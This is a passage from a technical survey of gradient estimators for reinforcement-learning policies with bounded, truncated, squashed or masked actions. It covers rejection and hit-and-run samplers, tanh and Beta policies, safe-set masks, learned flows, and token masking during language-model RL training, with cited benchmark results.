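In the numerical problem, $y = 0.5$ gives an action of 0.19 and a derivative of 0.37. The derivative changes across the interval as follows:

| Executed action | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $da/d\mu$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0 |

Actions at the bounds do not move, and those in the middle move most. The average over the policy is 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.11 for a single sample. An estimator that uses the truncated policy's score with an exact baseline has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the pathwise estimator needs about a seventh as many samples here for the same precision.

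The implicit formula needs only the sampled action, not the way the sampler produced it, so a learner can keep its rejection sampler, compute $y = F_T(a)$ afterwards and attach the derivative to the stored action. Jankowiak and Obermeyer (2018) derived the same one-dimensional formula in *Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick*. They point out that an approximate inverse function would distort the samples as well as the derivative, whereas an approximation in the implicit formula affects only the derivative.

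### The correction for acceptance-rejection samplers

Rejection is also a standard way to sample distributions that have no hard cut-off, such as the gamma distribution. The sampler draws from a convenient density $r$ and accepts with a probability proportional to $p/r$. Naesseth, Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Reparameterization Gradients through Acceptance-Rejection Sampling Algorithms*, split the gradient into two terms:

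$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[q'(a)\,\nabla_\theta a\big] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[q(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}\right].$$

The gradient has two terms. The first is the usual pathwise term, with the accepted noise held fixed. The second is a score-like correction for the changing distribution of that noise, and it shrinks as the proposal distribution gets closer to the target distribution.

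Applying this formula directly to a truncated Gaussian increases the error. For accepted actions, $p/r$ is $1/Z$, so the correction is $-J\,\nabla_\mu \log Z$, or +3.61. The total is 4.61 instead of 0.28 and depends on the constant 10 in the reward. The derivation by Naesseth and colleagues assumes that, for each value of the noise, $q\,p/r$ changes continuously with the parameters. Here that quantity jumps to zero when an action crosses the bound. Including the jumps adds −4.33, which brings the total to 0.28.

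The formula works if the proposals stay within the bounds. For a Gaussian with only a lower limit, Naesseth and colleagues list a sampler whose proposals all lie above that limit. With uniform proposals between −1 and 1, the first term disappears and the second becomes the truncated policy's score-function estimator. This estimator is correct, but it lacks the low noise that motivated the pathwise approach.

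Implicit derivatives, where available, have done better than this correction. Figurnov and colleagues compared the two on a topic model of 800,000 news documents, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The implicit method reached 896. The acceptance-rejection method reached 1,505 in its basic form and 907 with 20 auxiliary random draws per sample, which shrink the correction. The result is evidence about how noisy the two estimators are, but not about hard safety limits, because the distributions were smooth and the task was not control.

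### Several dimensions

For a box-shaped safe set and a Gaussian with independent components, the one-dimensional formula applies to each component separately. Holding the noise fixed can then give an update with the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. Suppose the mean is at the origin, both standard deviations are 1, and the safe set limits the first component to [−0.1, 0.1] and the second to [−3, 3]. If the critic's slope is (1, 1), the true gradient for the two means is about (0.003, 0.97). The fixed-noise gradient is (1, 1), which makes the first component's update far too large.

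When constraints tie the action's components together, Figurnov and colleagues' general method uses the distribution function of the first component, then that of the second given the first, and so on. Solving the resulting triangular system of equations takes little computation, but computing the distribution functions is harder. For a polytope, the first function requires the policy's probability in every slice of the safe set, which is an integral over all the remaining dimensions.

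Jankowiak and Obermeyer describe the general problem in terms of particles. Think of the policy as a cloud of particles that drifts as a parameter $\theta$ changes. If the particle at $a$ moves with velocity $v(a)$, the gradient is the average of $v \cdot \nabla_a q$, provided that the moving cloud always matches the changing policy:

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} + \nabla_a \cdot (p\,v) = 0.$$

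With a hard limit, particles also must not cross the boundary. Holding the noise fixed as $\mu$ changes gives every particle the same velocity, which pushes some of them across. In several dimensions, many velocity fields satisfy both conditions. They all give the correct gradient on average, but the variance of the estimate differs between them, and finding such a field for a complicated safe set is a separate research problem.

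Other fields handle the same boundary term. Lee, Yu and Yang estimate it by sampling extra points on the boundary, which is efficient if the boundaries are flat. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) replaces the jump with a smooth transition, which changes the objective slightly. In computer graphics, the boundary is an object's outline, which moves across the image as the object moves. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) covers methods that change variables so that the outline stays still, which removes the boundary term. The inverse-distribution sampler makes the same kind of change for an interval.

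### The differentiable samplers of Stolz and colleagues

In 2026, Stolz and colleagues proposed making rejection and hit-and-run differentiable so that SAC could use them with general convex safe sets. For rejection, they write each proposal as $\mu + L\varepsilon$, where $LL^\top$ is the covariance matrix, and differentiate the accepted one. For hit-and-run, they first shift and rescale the safe set $\mathcal{A}$ to

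$$\tilde{\mathcal{A}} = L^{-1}(\mathcal{A} - \mu).$$

They then draw noise $\tilde\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian truncated to $\tilde{\mathcal{A}}$ and execute $\mu + L\tilde\varepsilon$.

Their appendix proves that this procedure samples from the right distribution. It shows that the transformation turns a standard Gaussian into the policy's Gaussian and turns $\tilde{\mathcal{A}}$ into $\mathcal{A}$. A correct derivative needs more than that, because $\tilde{\mathcal{A}}$ contains both $\mu$ and $L$, and so the distribution of $\tilde\varepsilon$ changes with the policy. The proof does not address this. Treating $\tilde\varepsilon$ as independent noise gives the fixed-noise derivative and, for the mean, leaves out

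$$-\oint_{\partial\mathcal{A}} p(a)\,[q(a)-J]\,n(a)\,dS,$$

where $n$ is the outward unit normal. This is the boundary term from the one-dimensional calculation carried over to a surface, and it does not appear in their paper. For the disc of radius 1 with policy mean (0.5, 0) and unit standard deviations, the average action's true slopes are 0.22 and 0.23 in the two directions, and the fixed-noise slope is 1 in both. The paper does not link to code, so an implementation that handles the moving set differently is possible.

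Their method for boxes, the inverse-distribution sampler, has the right derivative. Some of the polytope versions, which have the omission, were still among the best SAC agents on all three tasks, so the omission clearly did not prevent learning. The comparison does not measure how much the omission hurt performance, because the safe sets also differed between the two groups.

There are two plausible reasons for this. First, the error is small when most proposals are safe. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, for example, the true derivative is 0.96. Second, a gradient that is too large but points in roughly the right direction does limited damage when the optimiser rescales its steps. But the error persists when the best action is at a limit. If $\mu$ is exactly on the upper bound, the true derivative approaches 0.36 rather than 1 as $\sigma$ shrinks.

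*FastDSAC* (2026) uses "truncation" differently, to mean computing actions for the critic's learning target as $\mu + c\tanh(u-\mu)$, which keeps them within a distance $c$ of the mean. This map is smooth and discards no noise, so the ordinary pathwise derivative would be correct. But the interval moves with the mean, so the map does not keep actions inside a fixed safe set.

### Correct gradients for general convex sets

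Hit-and-run can have a proper derivative if the code differentiates the whole chain. Each step draws from a one-dimensional truncated Gaussian along a line, so the inverse-distribution formula applies to it. The code holds the random directions and uniform numbers fixed, but it must differentiate through the current position, the endpoints of the line segment and the Gaussian along that segment.

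The closest published method is in *Slice Sampling Reparameterization Gradients*, by Zoltowski, Cai and Adams. Slice sampling also picks a random direction, but it draws uniformly from the part of the line where the density exceeds a random height. The method finds the endpoints of that part numerically and differentiates them implicitly. In tests on five-dimensional distributions, short chains gave biased gradients, with less bias as the number of steps increased. The estimates could still be less noisy than score-function estimates from exact samples.

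Hit-and-run has the same finite-chain bias. In the disc example, a single step starting at the origin gives a slope of 0.14 for the first component, compared with 0.22 for the truncated policy. Chains that sometimes stay put after an invalid move are harder to differentiate, because a small parameter change can turn an accepted move into a rejected one. *Gradient Estimation via Differentiable Metropolis-Hastings* (2024) handles these switches by weighing alternative trajectories of the chain.

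A SAC learner can also avoid differentiating the sampler. It draws two independent safe actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the same state and computes

$$\tfrac12\,\big[g(a_1)-g(a_2)\big]\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_2 \mid s)\big],$$

where $g(a) = q(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, $\lambda$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, and the code treats $g$ as a constant when differentiating. This is a score-function estimator in covariance form. Its average is the correct gradient of SAC's policy objective for the current critic, for a safe set of any shape, as long as the draws come from the truncated policy. Both $\log Z$ and its gradient cancel in the differences, although the critic's learning target still needs $\log Z$.

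In the numerical problem without an entropy bonus, estimates from one pair average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Using ten pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.11, the same as for one implicit derivative, but requires more critic evaluations and sampling time. The estimator follows from the covariance formula, but its performance in a full SAC run has not been tested.

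## Squashing functions, Beta policies and other bounded distributions

Clipping, projection and rejection start from a policy that can sample unsafe actions. A designer can instead choose a distribution that contains only safe actions, so every sample can be executed unchanged. For fixed bounds, a common choice is to draw a Gaussian sample and squash it with tanh.

### The change-of-variables term

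The policy draws $u$ from its Gaussian and executes $a = \tanh(u)$. Each action comes from exactly one value of $u$, so a small interval of actions has the same probability as the interval of $u$ that produces it. The slope of tanh is $1-\tanh^2(u)$, so squashing shrinks an interval's width by that factor and raises the density accordingly:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \pi_\theta(u \mid s) - \log\big(1-\tanh^2(u)\big).$$

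Here $\pi_\theta(u \mid s)$ is the Gaussian density. If the action has several components, the last term becomes a sum over them, as in *Soft Actor-Critic* (SAC, 2018).

A score-function learner can ignore this term. The learner differentiates the log-probability of a stored action, for which $u$ is a fixed number, so the term does not depend on $\theta$. The score is the ordinary Gaussian score of $u$, and the term also cancels in PPO's probability ratio. In the numerical problem, squashing gives an average reward of 10.30, and the true gradient for $\mu$ is 0.56.

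The term does affect entropy and pathwise gradients, because in both cases $u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ changes with the parameters. The entropy of the executed action is the Gaussian's entropy plus the average of $\log(1-\tanh^2(u))$, which is 1.42 − 0.90 = 0.52 in the numerical problem. Its gradient is −0.59 for $\mu$ and −0.12 for $\sigma$, while the Gaussian's own entropy has gradients of 0 and 1. A bonus computed from the Gaussian's entropy therefore widens the policy, although widening it here pushes the executed actions against the bounds and makes them less varied. He and colleagues tested this difference on their muscle model.

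The squashed policy's entropy has no closed form, which makes it easy to get the entropy gradient wrong in PPO code. Averaging $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over stored actions estimates the entropy correctly, but the gradient of that average is minus the average score, which is zero in expectation on a fresh batch. The code needs to draw new samples of $u$ that are differentiable with respect to $\theta$.

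Code should also store $u$, not only $a$, because in single precision $\tanh(u)$ rounds to 1 once $u$ exceeds about 9, and $u$ can then no longer be recovered from $a$. Computing $\log(1-\tanh^2(u))$ as $2\,[\log 2 - u - \log(1+e^{-2u})]$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero for large positive $u$.

### Weak gradients near the bounds

At $u = 3$ the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so the critic's gradient shrinks about a hundredfold as it passes through. *Beyond Distributions* reports that 46.4% of the samples from a trained SAC policy lay where the slope was below 0.05. Partly for this reason, *FastDSAC* drops squashing and uses a plain Gaussian with a bounded mean.

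Clipping is not always better, however. The table gives the true gradient for $\mu$ in the numerical problem, with $\sigma = 1$.

| $\mu$ | Clipped | Squashed | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.049 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 0.05 |

Squashing weakens the gradient gradually, even for actions well inside the bounds, whereas clipping leaves the gradient unchanged inside the bounds and removes it outside them. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that squashing was crucial for a policy that feeds random noise through a neural network, because without it many actions hit the bounds and training often failed.

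Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, tested whether restoring the lost gradient helps. The task was to bring a cart to rest at a target as fast as possible, which requires full thrust one way and then the other. Ordinary SAC averaged a return of −31.6 over ten seeds, close to the optimum of −30.3. With an added term that passed the critic's full slope to the policy's mean, the policy used more than 90% thrust on 99% of steps, but its return fell to −195.5 because it no longer switched direction at the right time. Restricting the term to actions with absolute values between 0.9 and 0.999 gave a return of −108.6. Runs in a driving simulator, mostly with one seed, showed no clear gain either.

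The small slope is part of the correct gradient, so cancelling it changes what the policy learns. Suppose a very narrow policy is trained with a critic of slope 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 0.1. The critic pushes the mean outward with strength $1-a^2$ and the entropy bonus pulls it back with strength $0.2a$, so the action settles at about 0.90. With the extra term that cancels the slope, the outward push never falls below 1 and the pull never exceeds 0.2, so the mean grows without limit.

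### The most likely action is not the squashed mean

Squashing maps a wide range of $u$ to a narrow range of actions near each bound. After squashing, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has two peaks, near −0.96 and 0.96, each almost twice as high as the density at 0. In the numerical problem, squashing the Gaussian's mean gives 0.46, while the average action is 0.30 and the most likely action is 0.99.

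When SAC is tested without randomness, it normally executes $\tanh(\mu)$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, argue that it should instead execute the most likely action, which they find by evaluating the density on a grid of about 5,000 points. With five seeds, this raised the average reward on all four simulated humanoid tasks, which have 61 action components. The correction applies only at test time. SAC's training formula already contains the change-of-variables term.

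The peak is an unreliable guide to the best action, though, because a small change in the standard deviation can move it a long way. For a centred Gaussian with standard deviation 0.7, the most likely action is 0. With 0.8, the most likely actions are 0.74 and −0.74, although the density there is only 9% higher than at 0. If the critic assigns the same value to every action, SAC should learn a nearly flat policy, and its peaks are then weak evidence of which action is best. A designer can easily evaluate both choices on the trained policy and keep the better one.

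The choice of squashing function also affects the shape of the action distribution. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) notes that the error function turns a centred Gaussian with variance ½ into an exactly uniform distribution. Tanh cannot do this for any Gaussian.

### Beta policies

The Beta distribution is bounded without squashing. For $x$ between 0 and 1, its density is proportional to $x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}$. The network outputs the two shape parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the executed action on the interval from −1 to 1 is $2x-1$. Liu and colleagues keep both parameters above 1 by adding slightly more than 1 to a softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, of the network's raw output $z$, which gives the density a single peak. The interval is fixed, so the ordinary score formula is correct and the score averages zero.

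With both parameters above 1, the density is zero at the bounds, so the policy rarely gets very close to full throttle. The gradient shrinks near the bound here too. With $\alpha = 99$ and $\beta$ just above 1, the average executed action is 0.98, and raising $\alpha$ by 1 adds only 0.0002. The score contains $\log x$ and $\log(1-x)$, one of which becomes infinite if rounding puts a sample exactly on a bound. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns that Beta policies can be numerically delicate there.

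Petrazzini and Antonelo used PPO to train agents to land a simulated spacecraft. They trained five agents per distribution and tested each for 100 episodes. When the agents sampled their actions, the Beta policy scored 273.6 on average and the clipped Gaussian 219.0. When they took the distribution's mean instead, the scores were 267.0 and 225.7. Different exploration is a more plausible cause of the gap than the gradient bias Petrazzini and Antonelo suspected, because the usual estimator for clipped actions is unbiased.

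### Truncated Gaussians with an adjusted spread

Lee and colleagues wanted a bounded policy that stays close to a Gaussian, so they used a truncated Gaussian. They pass the network's output $g$ through tanh to keep the location $\mu$ between the bounds, because the truncated policy's gradient can become numerically unstable when $\mu$ lies outside them.

This restriction makes it hard to execute a boundary action reliably. With $\mu$ at the upper bound of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the average action is only 0.60. Shrinking $\sigma$ would raise the average, but in standard PPO $\sigma$ is a learned parameter that does not depend on the state, so shrinking it for one state would reduce exploration in all of them. A clipped Gaussian avoids this problem because its mean can move past the bound in just that state.

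Lee and colleagues therefore multiply $\sigma$ by a factor that falls as $\mu$ approaches a bound. For bounds of −1 and 1, it is

$$d(\mu) = (1-d_{\min})\,\big(1-|\mu|^k\big)^{1/k} + d_{\min}.$$

They use $k = 2$ and $d_{\min} = 0.01$, so the factor is 1 at the centre, 0.87 at $\mu = 0.5$ and 0.01 at the bounds. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the factor reduces the spread to 0.005 and raises the average action from 0.60 to 0.996. The gradient for $\mu$ must include the effect of $\mu$ on the spread. Automatic differentiation includes it unless the code treats the factor as a constant.

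### Six policies on eight tasks

Lee and colleagues compared six policies under PPO: the clipped Gaussian, the same policy with the clipped-action estimator, a Beta policy, a tanh-squashed Gaussian, the plain truncated Gaussian and the scale-adjusted one. They trained each on eight MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds. The first table gives average returns for an initial standard deviation of 0.5.

| Task | Clipped | Clipped-action estimator | Beta | Squashed | Truncated | Scale-adjusted |
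|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5165 | 5399 | 4749 | 5175 | 5216 | 5554 |
| Walker2d | 3153 | 2871 | 2622 | 3559 | 2746 | 3619 |
| Ant | 4001 | 4124 | 3393 | 4099 | 4164 | 3972 |
| Hopper | 1705 | 1723 | 1448 | 1365 | 1825 | 1488 |
| Humanoid | 3059 | 3045 | 4102 | 2434 | 2074 | 3599 |
| Swimmer | 77.2 | 81.3 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 72.5 |
| Pusher | −38.2 | −42.3 | −48.2 | −42.3 | −40.9 | −41.1 |
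| Reacher | −6.04 | −5.28 | −5.03 | −5.63 | −4.75 | −4.88 |
| **Normalised score** | 0.609 | 0.679 | 0.311 | 0.451 | 0.554 | 0.747 |

The second table is for an initial standard deviation of 1. It leaves out the Beta policy because a single-peaked Beta distribution cannot be that wide.

| Task | Clipped | Clipped-action estimator | Squashed | Truncated | Scale-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
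| HalfCheetah | 1631 | 2454 | 3665 | 4508 | 4473 |
| Walker2d | 3214 | 3111 | 3227 | 2392 | 3279 |
| Ant | 3423 | 3760 | 3878 | 3793 | 4169 |
| Hopper | 1502 | 1630 | 1432 | 1465 | 1462 |
| Humanoid | 2729 | 3184 | 3348 | 1856 | 2742 |
| Swimmer | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.3 | 51.6 | 95.6 |
| Pusher | −49.9 | −49.2 | −52.3 | −46.9 | −45.7 |
| Reacher | −6.89 | −6.45 | −6.36 | −4.81 | −5.30 |
| **Normalised score** | 0.373 | 0.604 | 0.549 | 0.435 | 0.812 |

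The four bounded policies executed actions within 1% of a bound about 0–2% of the time, compared with roughly 10–30% for the two clipped policies on five of the locomotion tasks. At the smaller initial spread, however, the truncated, squashed and Beta policies all had lower normalised scores than the clipped Gaussian. If frequent boundary actions had limited the clipped Gaussian's performance, all four bounded policies should have scored higher.

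Lee and colleagues suggest that these three overcompensate and avoid boundary actions even where they are useful. Swimmer fits this explanation because it rewards large movements, and both clipped policies beat all the bounded ones there at the smaller spread. But the scale-adjusted policy also almost never executed an action within 1% of a bound, and it had the best overall score, so the boundary-action rate alone is a poor predictor of return. The rate also excludes actions such as 0.95, so it cannot be used to determine whether the adjustment helped by bringing actions closer to the bounds.

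The ranking also depends on the initial standard deviation. When it was 1, the truncated and squashed policies overtook the clipped Gaussian, whose return on HalfCheetah fell by two thirds. Clipping changes 32% of a centred Gaussian's samples at a standard deviation of 1 but only 5% at 0.5, so the clipped policy starts out with far more boundary actions at the larger value.

For each task, the normalised score gives 0 to the worst of the compared policies and 1 to the best, then averages over tasks, so a gap of 1.3 on Reacher counts as much as a gap of 2,000 on Humanoid. At the smaller spread, the truncated and clipped Gaussians each beat the other on four tasks, and many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. The scale-adjusted policy also has two extra settings, and the values used were generally the ones that did best in Lee and colleagues' own tests.

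They also ran four tasks with 38 or 61 action components, using five seeds. The scale-adjusted policy did best on all four, while the plain truncated Gaussian did worse than the clipped one on two. The evidence favours the scale-adjusted policy for PPO with fixed bounds but doesn't support replacing a clipped Gaussian with just any bounded distribution.

### Radial and linear maps into a changing safe set

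If the safe set is an interval that changes with the state, the policy can rescale its squashed output to the current interval. More complicated sets need a more general map, and Stolz and colleagues proposed two such maps in 2024.

The ray mask, which Walter and colleagues later tested with SHAC, pulls each action towards the safe set's centre $c$:

$$a = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(u)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(u)}\,(u-c).$$

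The two $\lambda$s are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $u$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action range. Suppose the full range is −1 to 1 and only actions from −1 to 0.2 are safe, so the centre $c$ is −0.4. A proposal of 0.5 becomes −0.01, and a proposal of 0, which was already safe, becomes −0.23. The formula guarantees a safe action only if $u$ lies within the full range, so a Gaussian proposal has to be clipped or squashed first.

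Within the full range, the ray mask is invertible, so each executed action comes from exactly one proposal and aliasing disappears. As with tanh, the change-of-variables term then has no effect on the score or on PPO's ratio, provided the mask does not depend on $\theta$. The mask does change the entropy, the average action and the most likely action, and a pathwise gradient must include its derivative.

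The *generator mask* works when the safe set is a zonotope, which consists of the points $c + Gz$ for which every component of $z$ lies between −1 and 1. The policy chooses $z$, and the action is $c + Gz$. This map is invertible only if the matrix $G$ is, but a zonotope usually has more generators (columns of $G$) than the action has components, so many values of $z$ give the same action.

For a Gaussian $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the executed action is also Gaussian, and its score for $\mu$ is

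$$G^\top (G\Sigma G^\top)^{-1}(a - c - G\mu).$$

Suppose the action is $z_1 + z_2$ and the policy over $z$ is a standard Gaussian. The samples (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) both execute 0.8. Their scores differ, but the executed action's score is (0.4, 0.4) in both cases, so using it removes noise, as the clipped-action estimator does. The formula for the executed action's score assumes that $z$ is unbounded. But the code must keep $z$ inside its box for safety, and the formula is no longer exact once the code clips $z$. Scoring the $z$ sampled before clipping remains correct.

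Stolz and colleagues compared these masks to ordinary PPO and to replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones. The table shows average returns over ten runs, and computing time on the walking task relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Reaching a goal | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 | 2.5 |
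| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1942 | 2.7 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1444 | 1.6 |

The masks clearly helped on the first and last tasks but did no better than random replacement on the 2D quadrotor. On the walking task, a limit on total power made more than 92% of the action range unsafe, and ordinary PPO failed because each violation ended the episode. The generator mask needed 36 generators for this task, which has only six action components. In early tests with 12 generators and a smaller safe set, it did better than the ray mask.

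### Learned maps

A *normalising flow* is an invertible neural network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) describes SAC's tanh as a one-step flow and builds further steps by hand from the constraints.

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) instead trains a flow on examples of safe actions. The policy chooses a *latent action*, which is a point in a box, and the flow turns it into an action for the current state. Each layer leaves some components unchanged and uses them, together with the state, to shift and scale the rest, which makes the layer easy to invert. DDPG can then differentiate through the flow without the zero gradients of projection. Invertibility also makes it possible to measure *recall*, the share of safe actions that the flow can produce from points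 in the box. If recall is low, the policy may be unable to produce the best action.

Collecting safe examples can be expensive. In Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the flow $f$ learns from the size of the violation alone. Its training loss for a latent action $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(z,s),s) - \log|\det J_f(z,s)|\big],$$

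where CV is zero for safe actions and grows with the violation, $J_f$ is the flow's derivative matrix and $\lambda$ is 1,000. The first term pulls actions into the safe set and the second spreads them out. A well-trained flow turns a standard Gaussian into a roughly uniform distribution over the safe set.

SAC then learns on the latent action. Since the flow's output is roughly uniform, the log-probability of the executed action is approximately

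$$\log \pi_\theta(z \mid s) + \tfrac12\|z\|^2 + K(s),$$

so the learner needs no derivative of the flow. Without the squared term, the agent struggled on every task. Brahmanage and colleagues drop $K(s)$ because it is the same for all safe actions in a state. That is harmless in the policy update, but $K(s)$ depends on the safe set's volume, and the critic's target compares different states. Dropping it there removes SAC's incentive to seek out states with larger safe sets. Many designers would welcome that change, but it is a change of objective.

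The learned maps can still output unsafe actions, which both methods then project. On eight robot tasks, the 2025 flow needed projection on 0.01–5% of training steps, compared with 0.03–61% for the earlier flow and 3–97% for SAC with projection. Returns were comparable to those of the projection methods. In two spaceship tasks where the constraints also had to be learned, 11–12% of episodes still ended in a violation.

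In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) first train a network to generate all safe actions about equally often, then train PPO or SAC to choose the network's latent input. The network need not be invertible. Several inputs may produce the same action, which makes the executed action's log-probability hard to compute. Their learners instead store the latent input and use its log-probability, which is correct because the trained network stays fixed. The entropy bonus then measures variety in the latent input, not in the executed action.

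One Gaussian over the latent input can produce actions on both sides of an obstacle, which helps exploration. But a continuous map turns a connected latent space into a connected set of actions, so if the safe set has two separate parts, a map that reaches both must also send some inputs to unsafe actions between them. A continuous map can cover a ring-shaped safe set, but only if it sends different inputs to the same action, which an invertible map cannot do.

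Theile and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm among obstacles and on an aircraft that cannot stop, with three agents per setting. It did slightly better than projection on the arm and clearly better on the aircraft, where the safety test was only approximate. PPO with redrawn actions learned quickly on the arm at first but then became unstable, which they attribute to wrong probability ratios. The learned map alone still produced some violations. On the arm, where standing still is always safe, replacing unsafe actions with no movement eliminated the violations and gave the best return.

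## Masks on the tokens a language model may sample

A policy that plays a board game or generates text chooses from a finite list of actions. Masking some of those actions is the discrete form of truncation, so the training code can again compute the gradient from the wrong distribution.

### The masked softmax and its score

A network for discrete actions outputs one number per option, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $\pi(i) = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. To apply a mask, the code replaces each forbidden logit with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, before the softmax. An allowed option then has probability $\pi^M(i) = \pi(i)/Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the allowed options. If the policy samples option $a$, the two possible scores are

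$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^M(a)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}\{a=j\} - \pi^M(j) & \text{if } j \text{ is allowed} \\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is forbidden,} \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}\{a=j\} - \pi(j).$$

They differ by $\nabla \log Z$, the same term that is missing with continuous actions. A baseline equal to the masked policy's value cancels it here too.

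Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the masked score gives the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Their example has four options with equal logits and a reward of 1 for every choice. When the third option is forbidden, sampling the first gives a masked score of (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The masked score averages to zero over the three allowed options, as it should when all choices are equally good. The unmasked score averages to (0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083), so without a baseline, updates that use it keep lowering the forbidden option's logit.

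The unmasked score also adds an error of $(J-b)(1-Z)\,\pi^M(j)$ to the gradient for each allowed logit, where $J$ is the average reward and $b$ is the baseline. When the baseline is below the average reward, this error raises the logits of the most likely allowed options most, which makes the policy more deterministic. A baseline above the average reward has the opposite effect.

A forbidden option's logit gets no gradient from the masked score, so training does not directly lower it. The logit changes only because the network shares parameters between outputs. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, average returns on their two largest maps fell from 40 to about 17.

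### Naive masking in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón trained PPO to harvest resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. They masked two of each action's eight parts, the unit that acts and the unit it attacks. Usually only two positions held a unit that could act, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. With "naive" masking, they sampled actions from the masked distribution but computed the update from the unmasked one. The table gives averages over four seeds. "Time to solve" is the share of training that passed before the average return exceeded 40.

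| Map | Masked score: return | Time to solve | Naive score: return | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 9% | 59.6 | 12% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 11% | 40.0 | 14% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 11% | 40.0 | 31% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 18% | 38.5 | 49% |

Agents trained with naive masking learned the task, but more slowly on every map, and the gap was widest on the two largest. On the smallest map, they also found extra resources on the far side. Penalising invalid actions instead of masking them worked far worse, giving returns of at most 1 on the three larger maps.

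The measured change in the policy between updates was also much larger with naive masking. Part of this change may have had no effect on behaviour. On the largest map, an untrained network gives the two valid units a combined probability of about 0.35% before masking. If training moves all the probability onto them, the unmasked probability of each rises 288-fold, although the masked policy still chooses between them with the same probabilities. PPO's ratio should be 1, but naive code computes a ratio of 288 and applies ratio clipping to it.

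### Top-k and top-p sampling during training

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Many systems restrict this choice even when every token is allowed. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. *Top-p* or *nucleus* sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches $p$. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $p$ is 0.8, the sampler keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3.

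In its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) argues for truncating sampling during reinforcement learning because the model otherwise occasionally samples extremely improbable tokens, which then become targets of the update. But if the update uses the full softmax, the sampling and training policies have different sets of possible actions, which DeepSeek says destabilises training. Its remedy, *Keep Sampling Mask*, stores the set of tokens kept at each position and applies the same mask to the current model during the update. DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with this mask kept the model's language consistent, but gives no figures to support this.

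DeepSeek trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. This baseline is the same at every token of an answer, so it doesn't reliably cancel the missing term. For example, when an answer is half written and almost certain to be correct, its expected reward is well above the group's average.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) counts seven that train with an uncorrected mismatch among 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclose their training sampler. It also cites three 300-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Final entropy was 3.63 with truncated sampling and the full softmax, 0.69 with no truncation, and 0.54 with truncation and a matching softmax. These are single runs, but the first differs greatly from the other two. The missing term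 raises entropy where the baseline is too high, because it then moves probability to tokens outside the kept set. The sampler never draws those tokens, so no low reward can push their probability back down.

The uncorrected run already used importance ratios, which reweight each sample by its probability under the full softmax divided by its probability under the truncated one. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) gives the formula. Before the first update, the ratio is $Z$ for every kept token, so it multiplies the missing term by $Z$ without removing it. In the three-token example, 90% of the error would remain. This fits the results in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, where importance ratios or ratio clipping left 98% of the drift after one update and made it seven times larger over four updates.

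Reweighting also can't recover the excluded tokens' contribution. At a single position, the missing contribution is at most $1-Z$ times the largest value being averaged.

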